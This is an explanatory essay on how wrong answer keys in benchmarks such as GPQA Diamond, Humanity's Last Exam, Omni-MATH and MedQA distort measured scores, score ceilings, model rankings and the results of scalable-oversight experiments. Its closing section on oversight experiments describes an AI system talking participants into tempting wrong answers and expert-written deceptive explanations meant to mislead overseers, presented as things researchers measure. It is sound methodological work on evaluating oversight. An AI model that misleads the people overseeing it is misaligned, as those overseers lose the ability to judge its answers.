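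The errors in this key narrow the gap between a perfect solver and a model with the same tendencies as the experts. The model gets 84.6% of the questions with a correct key right and matches 62% of the wrong keys, mostly because the same traps mislead it, so it scores 82.8%. Marked against the true answers, it would score 80.1%. The errors lower the perfect solver's score by 7.9 points and raise the model's by 2.7, which shrinks the gap from 20 points to 9.

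### Correcting a score

Solving the formula for *a* gives the correction:

*a* = (score − *e* × *r*) / (1 − *e*)

The difficulty is that *r* is usually unknown. The table shows what different scores imply when *e* is 7.9%.

| Measured score | *a* if *r* = 0 | *a* if *r* = 0.5 | *a* if *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 76.0% | 71.7% | 67.4% |
| 85% | 92.3% | 88.0% | 83.7% |
| 90% | 97.7% | 93.4% | 89.1% |
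| 95% | impossible | 98.9% | 94.6% |

At any score, moving *r* from one extreme to the other changes the implied accuracy by *e*/(1 − *e*), here 8.6 percentage points, unless part of that range lies above 100%. Uncertainty about *e* widens the range further. If all we know is that *e* lies between 5% and 10%, a score of 90% is compatible with any accuracy from 89% to 100%. Correcting the score by dividing it by 1 − *e* assumes that *r* is zero, which gives the highest estimate of accuracy.

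A builder who has found some wrong keys can estimate *r* as the share of them that the model matched. This estimate will tend to be too low, because re-checks find the least tempting errors most easily. In the running example, the expert-like model matches 62% of all the wrong keys but only 49% of those that a third expert would expose.

### Whose mistakes remain near the ceiling

As a model improves, it makes fewer mistakes, but the number of wrong keys stays the same. The following figures again use *e* = 7.9% and assume that the model's answer never matches a wrong key.

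| Accuracy on rightly keyed questions | Score | Answers marked wrong | Share of those on wrongly keyed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55.3% | 44.7% | 18% |
| 90% | 82.9% | 17.1% | 46% |
| 95% | 87.5% | 12.5% | 63% |
| 99% | 91.2% | 8.8% | 90% |

Errors in the answer key matter little when measuring a weak model, but they account for most of a strong model's apparent mistakes. In the audit of HLE's physics questions, reviewers blamed the question or its key for 86 of GPT-5.6-Sol's 98 failures. Progress also becomes hard to see. A model that goes from 98% to 99% on the correctly keyed questions has halved its real mistakes there, but the number of answers marked wrong falls by less than a tenth.

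If the model does repeat some of the answer key's errors, a smaller share of its marked mistakes comes from errors in the key. With *r* = 0.5 and an accuracy of 95%, that share is 46% instead of 63%.

### Questions without a single right answer

Ambiguous and unanswerable questions need their own term, because even a perfect solver has no definite score on them. If they make up a share *u* of the set and the model matches the key on a fraction *q* of them, then

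score = *a*(1 − *e* − *u*) + *e* × *r* + *u* × *q*

With *e* at 7.9% and another 5% of questions ambiguous (*u*), a perfect solver could score from 87.1% to 92.1%. If each ambiguous question had two equally natural readings, the expected score would be 89.6%. Adding *u* to *e* and calling the total "label error" would put the ceiling at 87.1%, which is right only if the solver never chooses the writer's reading of an ambiguous question.

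On free-form questions, *q* can fall to zero for a model that behaves well. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, revised Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 Olympiad-level problems. They tagged 247 problems (5.6%) as unsuitable for marking against a single answer because the problems depended on an image, asked for a proof or an estimate, or had some other defect. One problem asks for the perimeter of a figure that the set doesn't include. GPT-5 pointed out that the figure was missing and asked for it. The grading program marked this response wrong because the key was 23, so a model that guessed 23 would have scored higher. On another problem, GPT-5's estimate would have earned 18.44 of 20 points under the contest's own rules, but the grading program gave it no credit.

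### Expert agreement as a ceiling

David Rein of NYU proposes estimating the ceiling on meaningful scores from the rate at which experts agree. On the full pool of GPQA questions, that rate was 74%, counting cases where validators admitted a mistake as agreement. Rein would not read a higher score purely as a sign of being better at science, because the questions without agreement probably contain mistakes. He argues that these mistakes cost the test some range at the top but do little harm below 74%, so results up to that point remain valid.

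For GPQA Diamond, whose questions the builders chose based on the validators' answers, he puts the share of sound questions between 74% and 100%. He guesses that the share is near the top of this range, so he considers scores above 74% a fair measure of ability.

The lower end of that range is very conservative. In the running example, two experts agree on only 71% of the pool, but 92% of the questions they agree on have the right key. Shared mistakes make that lower end less conservative, because they raise agreement while lowering the true ceiling.

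For subjective labels, *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) cites simulations by Richie and colleagues showing that a model can match the answer key more often than annotators match one another. This is possible because a key that combines several people's votes is less noisy than any one person's answers. Inoshita also found that the ceiling on a model's score depends heavily on how it is estimated. For online comments sorted into seven emotion categories, with about 3.4 annotators per comment, the estimated share of unavoidable errors ranged from 26% to 39%.

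Rein's argument also assumes that models learn to answer the sound questions before they learn to match the flawed ones, so *a* would approach 1 before *r* rose much. But the two can rise together. The expert-like model has an *r* of 62% while its accuracy on rightly keyed questions is still 85%, so it gains some points from wrong keys while its score is still well below the ceiling.

### Why a score can exceed 1 − *e*

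A model scores above 1 − *e* whenever it matches enough of the wrong keys. It may also score above an estimated ceiling without making any mistake, if the estimate counts flawed questions whose keyed answer a competent solver would still choose. Rein's example, the GPQA question about Kraus operators, is one such question. Besides its faulty wording, it gave one operator the wrong coefficient, according to Rein. But a physicist who later wrote to him could tell that the keyed answer was correct, because it had the mathematical properties that any valid answer must have.

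Counting this question as faulty is reasonable, but the flaw doesn't lower a good solver's score. Rein expects many flawed questions to be like this, because writers' mistakes are often systematic or obvious slips. He suggests that scores above the ceiling will increasingly measure how well a model predicts question writers' mistakes. He considers this a useful skill, though it isn't the one the test was meant to measure.

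Models now score far above 74% on Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a table of independent test results, puts GPT-6 Astra first at 96.3%. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* table of September 1, 2026 doesn't include that model. Its leader is Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 95.45%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.20%. That gap is half a question out of 198, which is presumably possible because Vals AI averages results from two prompt formats. Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 95.3% in one table and 94.4% in the other, a wider gap than the one between Vals AI's top three. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores have saturated.

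These scores limit how many keys can be wrong. Since *a* can't exceed 1, the formula implies

*e* × (1 − *r*) ≤ 1 − score

For a score of 96.3%, the right-hand side is 3.7%, or about seven questions, so at most about seven keys can be wrong in a way that GPT-6 Astra does not reproduce. The limit on *e* itself depends on *r*.

| If the model matches this share of wrong keys | *e* can be at most |
|---|---|
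| 0% | 3.7% |
| 25% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 7.4% |
| 80% | 18.5% |

If only 74% of Diamond's questions were sound, GPT-6 Astra would have to match the key on at least 86% of the others, even if it answered every sound question correctly. That could happen if nearly all the flawed questions resembled the one about Kraus operators, but it is much less plausible if the keys are wrong in ways that a competent solver would notice.

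Two other checks suggest a similar number of doubtful questions. Recchia and colleagues set aside seven of the 198 as unreliable. The test in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* flagged six of 165 Diamond questions, on which stronger models tended to choose the keyed answer less often. Land and Bikel point out that the same pattern appears when weak models answer almost at random and strong ones choose a tempting wrong option. Both figures therefore count suspect questions rather than confirmed wrong keys, and nobody has shown that the two lists overlap. But if about seven keys are wrong and the best models answer differently on all of them, those models make almost no mistakes of their own on this set.

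A score above an estimated ceiling has at least three possible explanations:

- The estimate of *e* is too high, perhaps because it counts ambiguous questions, or because the re-checkers were wrong and the key was right.
- The model has seen the keys during training.
- The model shares the question writers' misconceptions, having learned from the same textbooks.

Inoshita treats a score above the ceiling as a sign of a problem rather than as evidence of superhuman ability. The causes he lists include a misjudged ceiling, leaked labels, and a mismatch between how the researcher calculated the ceiling and how the grader marks the answers. For example, a limit on how often a model can match one randomly chosen annotator doesn't apply to a score against the majority's label.

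Checking individual questions can help separate these explanations. Deriving the disputed answers in full would show whether *e* was too high. To look for leaked keys, a tester can change a number in a question so that the old answer no longer applies, and see whether the model still gives it. Unanswerable questions can also help detect leaks. One problem in Omni-MATH asks for the smallest positive integer that doesn't appear in any problem at a particular contest. Nobody could work this out without the contest papers, but GPT-5 gave the keyed answer. It may have guessed, but a model that matched many such keys would almost certainly have seen the material. If the model instead shares the question writer's misconception, its written reasoning should contain the same wrong step.

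### When the better model scores lower

Wrong keys can reverse a ranking even when both scores are below the ceiling. With *e* at 7.9%, a model that never repeats a wrong key can score lower than a less accurate model that repeats half of them.

| | Accuracy on rightly keyed questions | Match rate on wrong keys | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 0 | 87.5% |
| Model B | 93% | 0.5 | 89.6% |

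Model B leads by 2.1 points although it is worse on the sound questions and gives wrong answers to at least half of the others. Both scores are below the 92.1% ceiling, so Rein's advice to disregard differences above it would not have prevented the mistake. Testing on more questions from the same source would not have prevented it either, because that reduces the random error but not the bias.

The difference between two models' scores is

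(1 − *e*) × (difference in *a*) + *e* × (difference in *r*)

In this example, a difference of 0.23 in *r* cancels a 2-point advantage in accuracy. But the second term can't exceed *e*, so a lead larger than *e* means, sampling error aside, that the leading model is better on the correctly keyed questions. A smaller lead supports that conclusion only if there is some evidence that the models have similar match rates.

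Match rates can differ a lot. One reward model, trained on 40 million comparisons from public preference datasets, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels found by Land and Bikel, while similar models agreed with 38%. If *e* were 7.9%, it would gain about 3 points over those models. Reward models showed no tendency to match wrong labels on the factual multiple-choice questions, so the problem may be limited to benchmarks that ask for the best of several responses.

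The wrong keys that are easiest to find probably affect rankings the least. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning in language models, reviewed every multiple-choice question on which no more than one model matched the key. It found two wrong keys, both among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam. One was the key to question 13, which listed three sampling methods as "simple random, stratified, convenience", with the first two in the wrong order.

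If these two keys had not been corrected, a model that answered both questions correctly would have lost 8 percentage points on that part of the exam. But since almost every model's answers differed from these keys, nearly all the scores would have dropped by the same amount and the ranking would have stayed mostly the same. Wrong keys that match some models' answers but not others' can change the ranking, and a check that looks only for questions nearly every model fails will miss them.

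Uneven grading errors have a similar effect. When Ballon and colleagues marked five models' answers to the cleaned Omni-MATH problems with a second grading program, Gemini 3 Pro moved to first place. On the hardest problems, the original grader had scored one model 12 points lower than the second grader did, and another almost 4 points higher. Two mathematicians examined 100 of the cases in which the graders disagreed about GPT-5. They traced 14 of the disagreements to faults in the problem set, including 11 wrong or incomplete answer keys. The original grader was wrong in 96.4% of the other cases.

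A more capable grader doesn't protect against a wrong key, though. One problem is to find all pairs of positive integers (*m*, *n*) for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The key lists four pairs but omits others, such as (9, 2), for which 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave a general condition that covers all the solutions. The second grader, which had instructions to treat the key as correct, marked this correct answer wrong.

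### Relabelling MedQA

The work on MedQA described in *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* shows what happens to a real score when physicians remove doubtful questions. The Google researchers recruited 18 primary care physicians in the United States to review the test set's 1,273 questions. The physicians worked through each question in two steps, taking a little over four minutes on average:

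1. Without seeing the key, the physician selected every option that would be an appropriate answer. They also said whether the question referred to missing information, such as a figure or a laboratory result, and whether having it might change their answer.
2. The physician then saw the key and could change their answer.

The researchers recorded a label error if the physician's final answer did not include the keyed option, and an ambiguous question if the physician still selected more than one option. To reflect disagreement between physicians, they repeatedly drew committees of three votes for each question, sampling with replacement. When all three votes had to agree, the committees flagged 2.9% of questions for probable key errors and another 4.5% for missing information or ambiguity.

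Seeing the key raised the overlap in the physicians' answers from about 50% to about 75%. Some of them had presumably recognised their own mistakes, but others may have deferred to the key, so the 2.9% could be too low.

The researchers then recalculated the score of their model, Med-Gemini, without the doubtful questions. The last column below follows from their figures and the score formula.

| Filter | Questions left | Med-Gemini's accuracy | Match with the key on removed questions |
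|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.1% | |
| Unanimous vote to remove | about 93% | 91.8% | about 82% |
| Majority vote to remove | at least 79% | 92.9% | about 84% |

Med-Gemini made more mistakes on the removed questions than on the rest, but it still matched the key on most of them. If every question that a majority would remove had a keyed answer that a competent solver would reject, a perfect solver would score about 79%. Med-Gemini scored 12 points higher.

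Much of the high match rate probably comes from questions with missing information or ambiguity, since removing these made no significant difference to accuracy. If the model did as well on those questions as on the full set, it must have matched the key on roughly 70% of the questions with suspected label errors. This is a rough estimate from rounded figures, but it is far above the 0% match rate used to calculate a simple ceiling.

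Two explanations are plausible. The physicians may have rejected some correct keys, especially on questions outside their specialty. Med-Gemini may also have learned the habits of the question writers, because its developers trained it on 10,177 other MedQA questions. They had the model write explanations for the training questions and discarded any that led to an answer different from the key. Where a training key was wrong, this procedure kept only explanations that led to the wrong answer.

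By contrast, GPT-5.2 matched the original key on only 14% of the questions that Zhai and colleagues later changed in Humanity's Last Exam. Those corrections included changes to the wording, so neither figure measures *r* exactly, but the difference between them shows why a builder can't apply one set's match rate to another.

### Scores from different subsets

Med-Gemini's 92.9% on the filtered questions is not comparable with another model's score on all of MedQA. The previous best result on the full set was 90.2%, from GPT-4 with a specialised prompting method, and Med-Gemini beat it by 0.9 points on the same questions. Comparing Med-Gemini's filtered score with GPT-4's unfiltered one would triple that lead. Even the 0.9-point lead could come from errors in the key. If 2.9% of the labels are wrong, Med-Gemini would gain the whole lead by matching those wrong labels about 30 percentage points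 more often than GPT-4.

Like a strict agreement rule, this filter probably removes difficult questions, which the model would tend to get wrong too. When judging whether a question had a label error, individual physicians agreed with the unanimous vote 89% of the time if Med-Gemini had answered the question correctly and 75% of the time if it hadn't. The rise to 92.9% therefore reflects both a cleaner key and an easier test, and the published figures don't separate the two effects.

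In the running example, the expert-like model scores 71.1% on the full pool when one writer's answers serve as the key, 82.8% on the questions that two experts agree on, and 84.4% when five must agree. A reader who saw these scores in different papers might mistake the differences for progress. To compare models fairly, a tester has to use the same questions and key for all of them, and can then report results on the full and filtered sets side by side. Old results also need rescoring when a new version of a set appears. The version of GPQA Diamond that Recchia and colleagues prepared for oversight research leaves out the seven unreliable questions and changes the answer options in 19 cases, so scores on it aren't directly comparable with scores on the original.

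### Oversight experiments

Experiments on scalable oversight compare at least two parties, and the comparison depends on how each responds to wrong keys. One way to summarise the result is the share of the gap between weak and strong performance that the supervision method recovers:

share recovered = (supervised score − weak score) / (strong score − weak score)

The weak score might come from participants working alone, the supervised score from participants who can question an AI system, and the strong score from experts. If all three have the same match rate, *r*, on wrong keys, the errors in the key add *e* × *r* to every score and multiply every difference between scores by 1 − *e*. Both effects cancel when the share recovered is calculated, so the share is correct even though each score is wrong. The effects don't cancel when the match rates differ. The table below uses *e* = 7.9%.

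| | Weak | Supervised | Strong | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on rightly keyed questions | 50% | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| Scores if *r* is 0.3 for everyone | 48.4% | 66.8% | 85.3% | 50% |
| Scores if *r* is 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 | 48.4% | 69.2% | 83.7% | 59% |
| Scores if *r* is 0.3, 0.1 and 0.7 | 48.4% | 65.3% | 88.4% | 42% |

In the third row, the AI system talks participants into the tempting wrong answers that also misled the key's writers, while the experts in the strong group usually reject them. The method looks better than it is because these errors count as correct. In the last row, supervision helps participants reject most of the wrong answers in the key, but the strong party is a model that has learned those answers, so the method looks worse than it is.

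The bias matters more when the gap between weak and strong is small. If their accuracies were 85% and 90%, the measured gap would be 4.6 points, and a difference of 0.5 in match rates could add or remove 4.0 points. The gains of up to 36 points in the trial by Bowman and colleagues are less vulnerable to this bias, since wrong keys alone could explain a 36-point gain only if more than a third of the keys were wrong.

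Wrong keys can also distort the results of experiments that deliberately mislead the overseer. For each question in their version of GPQA Diamond, Recchia and colleagues supplied a deceptive explanation that argues for an option other than the keyed one. Experts revised these explanations where they could, to make the errors harder for non-experts to notice. If a key were wrong, the "deceptive" explanation might argue for the right answer. The experiment would then count overseers as deceived if they accepted it and vigilant if they rejected it.

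Leaving out the seven doubtful questions reduces this risk. An experimenter can reduce it further by saving every participant's answer and reasoning, then having an independent specialist examine the questions where careful overseers repeatedly reject the key. The specialist should also check a random sample of the questions where everyone agrees with the key.
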